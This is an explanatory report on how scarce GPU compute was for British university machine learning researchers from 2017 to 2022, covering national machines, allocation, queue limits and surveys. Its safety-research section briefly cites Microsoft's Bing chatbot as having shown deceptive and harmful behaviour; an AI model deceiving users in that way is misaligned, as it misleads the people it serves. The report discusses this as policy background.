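# Compute scarcity in British university machine learning research before 2023

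## What is compute, and how did British academics obtain it?

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a machine learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It is usually measured in arithmetic operations. Between 2017 and 2022, academics at British universities got their compute from a few shared public supercomputers, campus clusters, small machines bought with research grants, and commercial cloud services. Meanwhile, large technology companies trained models on thousands of specialised chips at a time. People who work on AI policy call this difference in access the compute divide.

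British official documents use the word "compute" more broadly. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), written by an expert panel under the Cambridge professor and Google vice-president Zoubin Ghahramani, uses it to mean whole systems of processors, memory, storage and networks. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes it as "the processing power behind every AI breakthrough". The narrow sense is more useful for comparing a university with a company, because operations can be counted.

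### Chips and operations

An ordinary processor, or CPU (central processing unit), has up to a few dozen powerful cores, each of which can work through long and varied chains of instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed it for drawing images, where every pixel needs much the same calculation. GPUs also suit neural networks, the models behind nearly all recent AI, because most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications can be done at the same time. Neural networks also tolerate rounding, so they can use shorter, less precise numbers than physical simulations usually need, and chips process these faster. The 2023 panel said that GPUs and similar chips were orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient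 than CPUs for AI work. Public reports tend to call such chips "accelerators". Nvidia's three generations of data-centre GPUs in this period were the P100 (2016), the V100 (2017) and the A100 (2020).

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOPS is ambiguous. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) points out that the hardware industry uses it for operations per second, while many research papers use it for a total number of operations. A leading smartphone performs about 10¹² FLOP per second, according to the 2023 panel, and Frontier, the American supercomputer that led the world ranking in 2022, performs about 10¹⁸.

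To size a training run, one multiplies speed by time. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives the formula:

training compute = time in seconds × number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 30% is often a reasonable guess. Operators of shared machines also use the word for the share of available time in use. In the paper's example, five GPUs run for two days, or 172,800 seconds. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is close to that of a V100 at low precision, the job uses 172,800 × 5 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

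Supercomputing centres allocate compute as time on their machines. Their usual unit for machine learning is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU used for one hour, and the job above would use 240 GPU-hours. An A100 can do far more arithmetic in an hour than a P100, so two awards of the same number of GPU-hours can provide very different amounts of compute.

### Training, fine-tuning and running

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes two phases in an AI system's work: training, in which the system learns from data, and inference, in which people use it. A language model, for example, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Running the model therefore takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter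 per token. Training takes about 6, because the software must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

By that rule of thumb, the five GPUs above could train a model with one billion parameters on about 4.3 billion tokens of text in two days. Processing a thousand tokens with the trained model would then take 2 × 10¹² FLOP, about one thirteen-millionth of the compute used to train it. An academic studying a model does not have to serve millions of users, but when a model has that many, these small amounts add up. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most of the compute available for AI is used to run models.

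Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. In the best-known case, described in *AI Model Registries* (2024), fine-tuning with human ratings of answers turned GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI that only continued text, into the conversational ChatGPT. Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than the original training, or pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes an exception in Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice the compute of its pre-training.

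A group that could never have trained a large model might still have fine-tuned or run one if the owner had released the parameters (an open-weight model) and the group had enough memory. Memory was a real obstacle. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an A100 holds 40 or 80 gigabytes. Loading a model of that size therefore takes five of the larger cards. Fine-tuning all of its parameters takes several times as much memory, because the software also has to store working values for each parameter.

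A frontier-scale model is one trained with about as much compute as the largest models of its year. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, told the 2023 panel that the compute behind notable models had doubled every six months and had grown 55 million times in twelve years. The panel's own report also gives a figure of ten billion times in about a decade, which would need a doubling every four months or less and does not fit the five to six months it gives elsewhere. The UK government's *Large-scale computing* (2021) estimates a supercomputer's working life at five to eight years. Even if compute doubles only every six months, the largest training run grows about a thousandfold in five years, so a university machine that could match the frontier when it opened would have been far behind well before it closed.

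### Who paid, and who decided

British funders sort public machines into tiers by size. N8 CIR, a computing partnership of northern English universities, describes Tier 3 as local, Tier 2 as regional, Tier 1 as national and Tier 0 as the largest international systems. Commercial cloud services and hardware bought with grants were not part of these tiers.

| Route | Who paid | Who decided on access |
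|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 national service | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body over the research councils | Research council panels, after a technical check |
| Tier 2 machine | Mainly the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) | An EPSRC panel for one share of the time, the partner universities for another |
| Tier 3 university cluster | The university | The university |
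| Machine bought from a grant | The research funder | The funder's reviewers, then the research group |
| Commercial cloud | A grant, department or institute | Whoever held the budget |

The general-purpose Tier 1 service was ARCHER, and from 2021 ARCHER2. Both were at EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. According to HPC-UK's *UK HPC Facilities*, academics could use ARCHER2 for free if their field came under EPSRC or the council for environmental science, and everyone else could buy time. Computer science comes under EPSRC, so most machine learning academics qualified.

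Tier 2 machines mattered more to them. EPCC's *Cirrus transformed into Tier-2 system* describes these machines as a bridge between university clusters and the national service, and as too expensive for most universities. EPSRC put £20 million into one round of Tier 2 machines. In 2019 it put another £34 million into nine centres, an average of under £4 million each.

Academics could get time on a Tier 2 machine in two ways. Those at one of the partner universities could often apply through the partnership. Anyone else in an EPSRC field entered a national competition, which from 2020 covered ARCHER2 and most Tier 2 machines in a single call. The competition ran about twice a year and supported projects of up to a year, according to the University of Manchester's *EPSRC Access to High Performance Computing* (2020). Applicants first sent a technical assessment to the machine's staff, who judged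 whether the work would run on it. Applicants then sent a full proposal to a panel. According to the University of Bath's *Secure your research funding*, the 2022 call opened on 4 July, technical assessments were due on 20 September and proposals on 18 October, and the panel met in the week of 28 November, 21 weeks after the call opened.

The 2023 panel observed that this system favoured excellent science over work towards a particular mission, so a proposal on AI safety would have competed on scientific merit with proposals on catalysts and turbulence. Consortia, which are groups of researchers in one field, received some of the computing time in blocks, and UKRI required them to allocate it by peer review.

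The 2023 panel counted about 42 universities and colleges that paid for their own Tier 3 clusters and ran them for their staff and students. Grants often paid for small systems as well. Once its grant came through, a group that bought a server with a few GPUs didn't need approval from an allocation panel to use it and queued only behind its own members, but it couldn't expand the server when a project needed more computing power.

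Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out GPUs on demand through their commercial clouds to anyone who could pay, with no scientific review. Researchers told the panel that they turned to cloud when public machines were full or too small, and some found the cost prohibitive. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, bought cloud credits on behalf of AI researchers. It is uncertain how many academics relied on cloud. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics internationally in April 2024 and found that very few did, and that most used their institution's own machines, typically four GPUs for some days at a time. The survey recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth, and took place after the years in question, so it is only a rough guide to Britain in that period.

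### Machines for simulation

Most of Britain's public supercomputing was physical simulation. To forecast the weather or test a jet engine on a computer, programmers divide the air into millions of small cells, give each processor a share of them and have the processors exchange results at every step. Other users in the government's 2021 survey modelled molecules, galaxies and nuclear warheads. Their programs had been developed for CPUs and would need extensive rewriting to run on GPUs, so a funder with thousands of such users had good reason to buy more CPUs. EPCC's *Access to HPC call open* (2021) says the national service is for "simulations and calculations that need parallelised processing cores", while Tier 2 offers a range of designs. The specification in EPSRC's *Access to High Performance Computing 2024* (2024) still lists only CPUs in ARCHER2's 5,860 computing nodes. The government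 also gave priority to simulation in its spending when it committed up to £1.2 billion over ten years, in 2020, to a supercomputer for the Met Office, the national weather service.

The 2023 panel reported that the UK had no dedicated AI compute resource and only a limited number of accelerators in its national systems. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong. JADE, a Tier 2 machine led by the University of Oxford, ran on GPUs, and its user guide describes it as the only Tier 2 centre designed for the needs of machine learning. However, it also served researchers who simulate molecules, and EPSRC gave it just £3 million. The panel was comparing Britain with countries such as Canada, which funded hundreds of the best GPUs for each of its three national AI institutes. In that comparison the claim holds, because Britain had nothing at national scale reserved for AI researchers.

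### Safety research and the claim about it

Safety research is technical work on why AI systems behave in unintended or harmful ways and how to detect or prevent it. It includes finding inputs that make a model fail, studying how networks work internally, designing training goals that a system cannot satisfy by cheating, and proving mathematically that a program stays within set limits. The term as used here excludes research on law, policy and the social effects of AI. Its boundary is unclear, since an academic who studied the reliability of image classifiers in 2018 might not have called the work "safety". Interest in the largest models grew with their public release. GovAI (2023) cited ChatGPT and especially Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as systems that had shown deceptive and harmful behaviour, and argued that models built with large amounts of compute tend to develop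 unpredictable abilities.

While the government was preparing its review, several people linked scarce compute to safety. *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence from a group of AI governance experts, urged the government to manage the risks of compute-intensive AI as part of its compute strategy. The review panel went further and wrote that some academics depended on industrial or foreign partners for compute and so lost independence, with implications for oversight and safety. It also reported evidence, which it called anecdotal, that the shortage was pushing AI researchers out of universities and out of the country. The panel's report also argued for public spending on compute, which is a reason to look for firmer evidence.

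The claim itself has two parts:

- The shortage of compute kept British academics from doing safety research on frontier-scale models.
- The shortage pushed them towards small models and theory.

Either part could be true without the other. The first requires that academics had the skills and the wish to do such work, and that a lack of compute stopped them. Other obstacles could stop even a well-equipped university. A company might keep its model's parameters private and sell only API access, meaning use over the internet on the company's own machines, or the university might lack engineers who know how to run a job across hundreds of GPUs. The second part requires evidence that academics changed direction. British computer science had strong traditions in logic, statistics and program verification long before anyone trained a large language model, and an academic who worked on theory in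 2021 may simply have preferred it.

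## Which machines could British academics use between 2017 and 2022?

The main public machines that British academics could apply to use for training neural networks had 536 GPUs in 2017, all P100s, and about 1,300 by the end of 2022, roughly half V100s and half A100s. Machine learning researchers shared these machines with chemists, engineers and physicists. Another 456 A100s were in a machine for theoretical physics in Edinburgh, which accounts for almost half of the "fewer than 1,000" A100s that the UK government reported in its 2023 compute review.

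The table lists each machine's GPUs at opening, or after an upgrade where noted. EPSRC paid for all the machines except Tursa and parts of the two at Cambridge.

| Machine | Years | GPUs | Cost | Host | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADE | 2017 to September 2021 | 176 P100s | £3m | Hartree Centre | Machine learning, data science, molecular simulation |
| Wilkes2 | June 2017 to February 2022 | 360 P100s | Part of a larger service | University of Cambridge | All sciences, industry |
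| Isambard 1 and 2 | May 2018 to 2024 | 8 P100s, 8 V100s | £3m, then £4.1m | Met Office at first | Scientific simulation on Arm processors |
| Cirrus (GPU upgrade) | 2020 award, funding to early 2024 | 144 V100s | £3.5m | EPCC, Edinburgh | All EPSRC sciences |
| JADE 2 | 2020 award, last jobs November 2024 | 504 V100s | £5.5m | Hartree Centre | Machine learning, molecular simulation |
| Tursa | In service by 2022 | 456 A100s | Part of DiRAC | EPCC, Edinburgh | Theoretical physics and astronomy |
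| Baskerville | From September 2021 | 184 A100s | £4m | University of Birmingham | Machine learning, simulation, imaging |
| Wilkes3 | From October 2021 | 320 A100s | Part of a larger service | University of Cambridge | All sciences, industry |
| Sulis | From November 2021 | 90 A100s | £3m | University of Warwick | Large batches of small simulations |
| Young (GPU upgrade) | From March 2022 | 48 A100s | Extra EPSRC grant | UCL | Materials and molecular modelling |

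### JADE and JADE 2

JADE, the Joint Academic Data Science Endeavour, was Britain's first national machine for machine learning. EPSRC announced it in March 2017 as one of six new Tier 2 centres. The University of Oxford's *£3m awarded to Oxford-led consortium for national computing facility* (2017) describes 22 Nvidia servers, each with eight P100 GPUs, for a total of 176. A fast direct link called NVLink connected the eight GPUs within each server. GPUs that train one model together exchange results at every step, so a slow connection slows training.

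Six of the consortium's eight universities joined for their machine learning groups: Oxford, Edinburgh, Sheffield, King's College London, Queen Mary and UCL. Bristol and Southampton joined for data science and molecular dynamics, which simulates how the particles in a molecule move. Five universities also created software engineering posts to help researchers use the machine, so the consortium already treated skilled staff as a separate need from hardware.

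JADE's chips were P100s, according to Oxford's launch announcement and the Hartree Centre, the public computing laboratory that housed the machine. A later University of Sheffield page, *JADE (Tier 2 GPU cluster)*, mistakenly lists them as V100s. In the 2017 round, Edinburgh used its £2.4 million to extend Cirrus to 10,080 CPU cores and add storage rather than to buy GPUs, according to EPCC (2017).

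In February 2020 EPSRC awarded £5.5 million for JADE 2, the successor to JADE. It had 504 V100 GPUs, eight in each of 63 servers, with 32 gigabytes of memory per GPU, according to the University of Sheffield's *JADE II (Tier 2 GPU cluster)*. According to the University of Oxford's *JADE consortium wins £5.5 million funding for High Performance Computing* (2020), the machine was dedicated to AI and molecular dynamics and would also support UKRI's new doctoral training centres in AI, so many of the intended users were students. Wes Armour, who led the project, put the combined total for the two machines at more than 700 GPUs. Their specifications add up to 680, and academics had both machines only until JADE closed in September 2021.

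The consortium also grew, from 8 universities to 18, with the Alan Turing Institute and the laboratories of the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) as further partners. As a result, JADE 2 had 28 GPUs per university, compared with 22 on the original JADE, though each of its GPUs was considerably faster. It ran its last jobs in November 2024, when its V100 GPUs were a seven-year-old design.

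CIMdata's *Atos partners with University of Oxford on largest AI supercomputer* puts the contract with the supplier, Atos, at £5 million over four years, or about £10,000 per GPU. A second machine of the same size would have cost less than 0.5% of what the government committed to the Met Office's supercomputer that year.

### Cambridge and Birmingham

By June 2017, Cambridge had a cluster called Wilkes2 with 360 P100s, about twice as many as JADE, although Oxford and the Hartree Centre both announced JADE as the largest GPU facility in the country. Cambridge had run GPU clusters since 2009, mostly for simulation. Spiga (2017), in *Early Experiments using GPU Direct on Wilkes-2*, describes the users of Cambridge's 2013 cluster as working mainly on fluid dynamics and astrophysics.

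EPSRC had paid for 200 of the GPUs in Wilkes2. According to its machine specification (EPSRC, 2022), 65% of these were for the national competition, 15% for EPSRC researchers at Cambridge and 20% for industry. Academics who applied through the competition, across all the fields EPSRC covers, therefore shared the equivalent of 130 P100s. Wilkes2 also aged quickly, falling from 368th in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers in June 2019 to 468th that November (TOP500, *Wilkes-2*).

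Wilkes3, which replaced Wilkes2, entered general service in October 2021 with 320 A100 GPUs across 80 servers. Each A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, five times as much as a P100 in Wilkes2. According to the University of Cambridge's *CSD3 Upgrade October 2021*, half of the P100s left service in November 2021 and the rest were due to go in February 2022, and the price of a GPU-hour became £0.55 to reflect the cost of the new chips.

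The University of Cambridge's *High Performance Computing* lists a peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at low precision for each server, so all 80 servers together could reach about 10¹⁷. JADE 2 could reach about half of that with 504 V100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each.

Wilkes3 was not mainly a machine learning facility either. It was part of a larger Cambridge service that was also offered to companies. Shainer's *NVIDIA Accelerates World's First TOP500 Academic Cloud-Native Supercomputer to Advance Research* lists the service's funders as EPSRC, the Medical Research Council, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and two STFC computing programmes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ampere GPU Nodes*, Wilkes3 grew to 90 servers in July 2023, after this period.

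The University of Birmingham won £4 million in 2020 for Baskerville, a high performance computing facility. *New £4m high performance computing facility to be established*, the university's announcement, lists computer vision and language processing among the intended uses, along with molecular modelling and materials science. The partners were the Alan Turing Institute; the Rosalind Franklin Institute, which develops imaging for biology; and Diamond Light Source, the national synchrotron, where scientists study materials with very bright X-rays. Iain Styles, the computer scientist who led the bid, called access to accelerated computing "a major bottleneck in computational research".

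Baskerville had its first trial users in June 2021 and launched officially on 14 September with 184 A100 GPUs, four in each of its 46 servers. Two early users described their work in the University of Birmingham's *The Launch of Baskerville*. Hector Basevi of Birmingham was training neural networks to judge physical stability from images. Matthew Foulkes, a physicist at Imperial College London who got access through the national competition, was using neural networks to solve the equation that governs electrons in molecules. Foulkes's project was both machine learning and quantum physics, so any division of GPU time between "AI" and "science" can only be approximate.

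Counts of Baskerville's servers and GPUs vary because the machine changed. The 2023 review's figure of 208 A100s implies 52 servers. Advanced Research Computing's *Introduction to Baskerville* gives 57 servers and 228 A100s for March 2025. The University of Birmingham's *Baskerville System* gives 48 servers with A100s and two with the newer H100.

### Isambard and the smaller machines

EPSRC spent £7.1 million on Isambard 1 and 2, more than it spent on JADE 2, but they were of little use for machine learning because their processors were CPUs. GW4, an alliance of the universities of Bath, Bristol, Cardiff and Exeter, built them with the Met Office and the manufacturer Cray to test whether a supercomputer could run on Arm processors, a British design best known for its use in mobile phones. GW4 reports more than 900 users over six years, with work on Parkinson's disease, osteoporosis drugs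 and wind farms.

Isambard's GPUs were in a separate cabinet used to compare different kinds of chip. GW4's hardware description lists four servers with two P100s each, four with one V100 each and two with two V100s each. That is 16 GPUs in total, the same number as in two JADE servers. Isambard-AI, a £225 million GPU machine announced after this period, is a different system.

Cirrus in Edinburgh was more useful. EPCC's *Cirrus Phase II* (2020) announced 144 V100s as part of a £3.5 million award that also funded the rest of the machine's operation for four years. EPCC presented the upgrade mainly as preparation for future supercomputers that would mix CPUs and GPUs, but researchers could also train neural networks on it. EPCC also ran a Cerebras CS-2, an AI machine with 850,000 small cores instead of GPUs.

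Sulis, at Warwick, had 90 A100s. The University of Warwick's *New Tier 2 HPC platform launched by HPC Midlands+* says that its users wanted to repeat modest simulations thousands of times with different inputs. The design suited that work, but each server had only three A100s, with no fast direct link between them. Sulis' *GPU jobs* says that the servers are unlikely to suit large models that need the memory of several GPUs at once. A researcher could still have made good use of Sulis to train and compare a hundred small networks.

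UCL's machine Young gained 48 A100 GPUs at the end of March 2022, according to *Young Events and Training* from the MMM Hub, a partnership for materials and molecular modelling. The Hub reserved 70% of Young for its own partners.

The table is incomplete. RSE Sheffield's *HPC-SIG and HPC Champions, update on the state of Archer* (2020) reports two more Tier 2 centres in the 2020 round, one for the N8 universities of northern England and one, Kelvin-2, for Queen's University Belfast and Ulster University. The total of 1,300 GPUs is therefore a minimum.

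### Clusters inside universities

The national figures also leave out the GPUs that universities bought for themselves. Queen Mary University of London's *SBG Nodes* describes five GPU servers with a total of 8 V100s and 12 A100s. If each of the 42 or so institutions with a Tier 3 cluster had owned 20 such GPUs, they would have had 840 in total, more than half as many as the national machines. That estimate is weak because it is based on one university, and some will have had many more GPUs and others none.

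Even a large total capacity would have been split among small systems. UCL ran several clusters, including Myriad, which was for general high-throughput work and was meant for jobs that fit within a single server, according to UCL's documentation. The 2023 panel described researchers at UCL and King's College London who needed a large cluster for models of brain scans. Public machines could not support the project, so the researchers bought local clusters with dozens of GPUs and used a company's supercomputer for free.

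Oxford and Imperial researchers could access several hundred GPUs through JADE 2, and Cambridge researchers could use both JADE 2 and the Wilkes machines. Academics could use local clusters to develop methods and test them on small models, but they needed the national machines for jobs that required a hundred GPUs at once.

### The count of A100s

The 2023 panel wrote that researchers had fewer than 1,000 A100s available. A footnote lists 456 in Tursa, 320 in Wilkes3 and 208 in Baskerville, for a total of 984. Machine learning researchers could not normally use Tursa, which had the most.

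EPCC housed Tursa in Edinburgh for DiRAC, the STFC's computing facility for theoretical physics. According to DiRAC's *Extreme Scaling Service (Edinburgh)*, the machine is optimised for calculating how quarks and gluons make up larger particles such as protons. The processors have to exchange results continually, as in other large simulations, so DiRAC gave every GPU its own fast network card.

EPCC's *DiRAC* describes DiRAC's users as theorists in particle physics, astrophysics, cosmology, planetary science and nuclear physics, who applied to a DiRAC committee once a year. The committee's 2021 invitation, in UK Solar Physics' *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee 14th Call for Proposals*, went to the theory and modelling communities in astronomy, astrophysics, particle physics and nuclear physics, but not to computer scientists. A physicist could propose a calculation that used neural networks,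 and DiRAC's director could grant small amounts of time for trials. DiRAC had also supported some AI projects with NHS hospitals. But computer scientists had no regular way to apply for time to train or study a language model.

DiRAC now describes Tursa's design as very well matched to training large language models, and SHAREing, a British research computing project, reports that the machine has performed well at it. In 2022 Tursa had the largest group of A100s in a British public machine, but STFC had reserved it for physics. This part of the shortage therefore came from a decision about who could use the chips. The decision was reasonable, since DiRAC had designed the machine for physicists and they had plenty of use for it.

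Without Tursa, the panel's count falls to 528 A100s. Running continuously, these would supply about 4.6 million GPU-hours a year, shared among all the fields that used Wilkes3 and Baskerville, including medicine, fusion and materials science. DiRAC's physicists also received some of the time on Wilkes3, so they used two of the three machines the panel counted.

The panel's figure of "fewer than 1,000" also omits the 90 A100s in Sulis and the 48 in Young. With them, public machines held 1,122 A100s, so the figure is too low as a total. It is still too high as a count of the A100s that AI academics could apply to use, because only 666 were in machines open to machine learning researchers.

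The supply also included 648 older V100s: 504 in JADE 2, which the panel mentions in a footnote, and 144 in Cirrus, which it leaves out. An A100 has about three times the peak speed of a V100, so these chips equal roughly 216 A100s. In total, the national machines open to machine learning had the peak speed of just under 900 A100s at the end of 2022. Most of that capacity was new, because Baskerville, Wilkes3, Sulis and Young were not available before the middle of 2021. Until then, academics worked on V100s and P100s.

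### Public machines in other countries

GPU counts are a better guide than the usual supercomputer ranking to what each country offered AI researchers. The ranking measures how fast a machine solves equations with long, precise numbers, as physical simulations require. A Wilkes3 server is 24 times faster at the short numbers that suit neural networks. In November 2022 Britain ranked tenth in the world by total supercomputing capacity, and its fastest public machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th, but ARCHER2 has no GPUs in its main system.

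The 2023 panel compared Britain with Leonardo, a European machine in Italy with about 14,000 A100s, and Perlmutter, an American one with about 6,000. Researchers in other sciences also shared both machines, so the fair comparison is with all 1,122 British A100s. Leonardo had about twelve times as many, and Perlmutter had about five times as many.

Population accounts for much of the difference. Perlmutter had about 18 A100s per million Americans, Britain's public machines had about 17 per million Britons, and Leonardo had about 31 per million people in the European Union. This comparison favours Britain because it counts all of Britain's public A100s but only one machine elsewhere, and the United States had other large public systems. Leonardo arrived only in 2022, so it did not put British academics behind for most of the period.

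For training a large model, the size of the biggest single machine matters more than the number of GPUs per person, because the GPUs have to work on the same job. Wilkes3, the largest A100 machine open to British AI researchers, had 320 GPUs. Perlmutter had about 19 times as many and Leonardo about 44 times as many.

A public machine of moderate size could train a large language model. Researchers in France trained BLOOM, an open-weight model, on 384 A100s of the public supercomputer Jean Zay for about four months. In Britain, only Tursa had that many A100s.

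Canada, which is closer to Britain in size, has hundreds of GPUs for each of three AI institutes, or at least 600 in total for AI researchers alone. The nearest British equivalent, JADE 2, had 504 GPUs of an older generation, which AI researchers shared with people simulating molecules.

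## How much of a shared machine could one research group get?

One researcher could use up to about a tenth of JADE 2 at a time, and normally only by running separate jobs with one or eight GPUs each. Baskerville accepted larger jobs, and its current limit is 32 GPUs. Both machines were nearly full in 2022, so researchers often had to wait even for the GPUs they were allowed.

### Getting onto JADE 2

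Academics at the 18 consortium universities could get time on JADE 2 through their own institution. Anyone else had to compete for it in an EPSRC call, which took months. Oxford users also needed a Hartree Centre account, even if they already had one for the national service, according to *JADE* by Oxford ARC, the university's research computing team. The university owned the machine, but Hartree staff ran it, so the ARC team had no administrative access and could give less help than on Oxford's own clusters.

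The average of 28 GPUs per consortium university, or three and a half servers, probably overstates their real shares, because some of the machine's time went to applicants from outside the consortium. If a university had 50 users, 28 GPUs would have provided about half a GPU each. But few people train models all the time, so one user could often have far more than that. This is the main advantage of a shared machine over a small server bought with a grant.

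### The queue and its limits

To train a model on JADE 2, researchers usually wrote a short script that listed the program to run, the number of GPUs and the maximum time. They submitted it to Slurm, a scheduler that starts each job when enough GPUs are free. The GPU servers had no internet connection, so users had to install their software and download their data beforehand.

JADE's *The Slurm Scheduler* lists three partitions, or groups of servers for different kinds of job. Thirty servers ran jobs that needed all eight GPUs in a server. These jobs could last up to 24 hours, and each user could run up to five at once. Another thirty servers ran single-GPU jobs for up to six days, with a limit of eight per user. The remaining three servers were for tests of up to an hour.

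A user who reached both of the main limits would have had 48 of the 504 GPUs, spread over 13 jobs. That suited someone comparing 13 versions of a small model, but it did not let them train one model on all 48 GPUs. Six users at their limit were enough to fill the whole-server partition.

It is unclear whether ordinary users could run one job across several JADE 2 servers. A fast network connected the servers, and Slurm can run jobs across more than one. The user guide gives no maximum number of servers per job, but it reserves the whole-server partition for jobs that "occupy an entire node", meaning one server. Its sample job list includes a job running on four servers, but the list is probably only an illustration, because it also shows a four-server job in the single-GPU partition. No job could have used more than the 240 GPUs in the whole-server partition unless staff had reconfigured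 the machine.

Baskerville ran jobs across servers. Baskerville's *Job Submission* includes the output of an eight-GPU test from 28 September 2021, two weeks after the official launch. Each server has four GPUs, so Slurm rejects a request for eight GPUs on one server but accepts one for eight across two. The test program was written for a single server, so it found only four GPUs and left the other four idle. To train a model on several servers, researchers needed software that could divide the work and exchange results over the network.

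Baskerville's *Running Jobs* limits a job to eight servers, or 32 GPUs, for ten days, though users can contact staff about anything larger. Sulis' *Resource Limits* and King's College London's *Scheduler policy* set different limits. The table gives the largest job each machine allows without special permission, assuming one server per job on JADE 2. The limits for Baskerville, Sulis and King's are recent and may have been different in 2022.

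| Machine | GPUs per job | Longest run | GPU-hours per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADE 2, single GPU | 1 V100 | 6 days | 144 |
| JADE 2, whole server | 8 V100s | 24 hours | 192 |
| King's College London cluster | 8 A100s | 48 hours | 384 |
| Sulis | 30 A100s | 48 hours | 1,440 |
| Baskerville | 32 A100s | 10 days | 7,680 |

The largest job Baskerville allows can use 40 times as many GPU-hours as a whole-server job on JADE 2. Baskerville's A100s have about three times the peak speed of JADE 2's V100s, so that job could do about 120 times as much arithmetic.

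A day on one JADE 2 server was still enough for useful work. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 result in which researchers trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, in 24 hours on eight GPUs, the same time and number of GPUs as JADE 2's whole-server limit. It also cites a case in which fine-tuning RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, for a standard language task took about seven minutes on one GPU.

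### Saving and restarting

Slurm stops a job when its time runs out, even if the program has not finished. To train a model for longer, researchers had to save its parameters and the optimiser's working values to disk at intervals (checkpointing), then submit another job to load the saved files and continue. King's College London recommends this to users who need more than its 48-hour limit, and notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine learning packages, have checkpointing built in.

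Long runs were therefore still possible under the time limits, but they were slower and harder to manage. From timed training steps, *$100K or 100 Days* estimates that eight A100s would take nine days to train Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. At a third of the speed, eight V100s would take about 27 days, so a researcher on JADE 2 would have needed at least 27 jobs in succession. An average wait of six hours before each job would have added about a week.

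The training would probably also have taken longer in 2021, because the estimate depends partly on newer software. Without any of the paper's optimisations, training the same model on four A100s would take 41 days instead of 18.

With a 24-hour limit on each job, every server in the partition became free at least once a day, so nobody had to wait for another group's month-long run to end.

### How full the machines were

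The directors of the public machines told the UK government's 2023 compute review about the demand for time on them. Baskerville was in use for an average of 82% of its available time in 2022, with a peak of 96%. JADE had reached its target of 80% use of the time available to academics. CSD3, the Cambridge service that includes Wilkes3, had allocated all its time six months ahead.

A machine that is 80% in use is close to full in practice, because jobs come in different sizes and finish at different times. If the next large job needs eight servers and only five are free, the scheduler has to keep those five available until three more are free, or the large job may never start. Baskerville's scheduler uses the gap for smaller jobs, a method called backfill. Jobs submitted with a realistic running time are more likely to fit into such a gap, but there is not always a job of the right size and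 length.

At 82% utilisation, about 33 of Baskerville's original 184 GPUs were idle on average. The largest permitted job could use about that many, but they would rarely all have been free at the same time for ten days.

The three figures measure different things. Cambridge's covers time promised to users on the service's CPUs as well as its GPUs. JADE's excludes any time set aside for non-academic users. None shows how long people waited, or how many never applied because they expected to be turned down. A GPU counts as busy once a job has reserved it, even if the program leaves it idle, as Baskerville's test program did. The directors had an interest in showing high demand, since the panel was considering whether to recommend new machines. Still, Slurm records what each job reserves, so a utilisation rate is harder to exaggerate than a general complaint about shortage.

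There is less evidence about the size of individual awards. One researcher told the 2023 panel that they had received six times as many GPU-hours on European machines as they could get in the UK.

### What British researchers said they needed

UKRI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to review what AI researchers needed, and the Institute did so with the consultancy Technopolis. Their survey took 15 to 20 minutes and asked about compute, access to data, and skills. Laird (2022), in *Survey*, invited all users of British research computing, including organisations that did not yet use AI, to respond by 8 April 2022. *Your current and future needs for AI* (2022), from the environmental data centre CEDA, invited researchers in universities and industry. The respondents could therefore have included ecologists who used AI to sort photographs as well as people who designed new models.

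Technopolis Group's *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023) announced the results and called for more powerful compute, easier access to data and more training. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the figures:

- Half of the respondents said that the compute available did not match their requirements.
- Access to machines with GPUs was their highest priority.
- Next came more research software engineers (62%), training for researchers (61%) and funding for technical support (61%).
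- Even among those already developing or applying AI, 37% rated their skills in organising data or code as poor or very poor.

The summary does not give the number of respondents or the percentage who asked for GPUs, so it is unclear how many more asked for GPUs than for engineers. People who were short of compute may also have been more likely to fill in a survey about it. But the answers suggest that more GPUs would have solved only part of the problem. According to Gilbert + Tobin, universities typically had few technical specialists to cover all their departments and struggled to match large technology companies' salaries.

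Most British researchers in the survey relied mainly on machines owned by their group, laboratory or institution, and about half also used commercial cloud. In *$100K or 100 Days*, by contrast, 85% of respondents had no cloud budget. The two results are compatible because the British survey included industry, where cloud is common, and anyone who had tried out a prototype on a rented GPU would have counted as a user. Neither result shows that British academics could rent enough GPUs for a large project.

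### Comparisons with researchers elsewhere

In July 2021, an international survey by Lee and colleagues asked members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing, how many GPUs they could use. It received 312 responses. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 62% had fewer than the eight GPUs in one JADE 2 server. Of all respondents, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked compute.

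The survey recorded only world regions. About 126 respondents were in Europe or the Middle East, and some unknown number of these were British.

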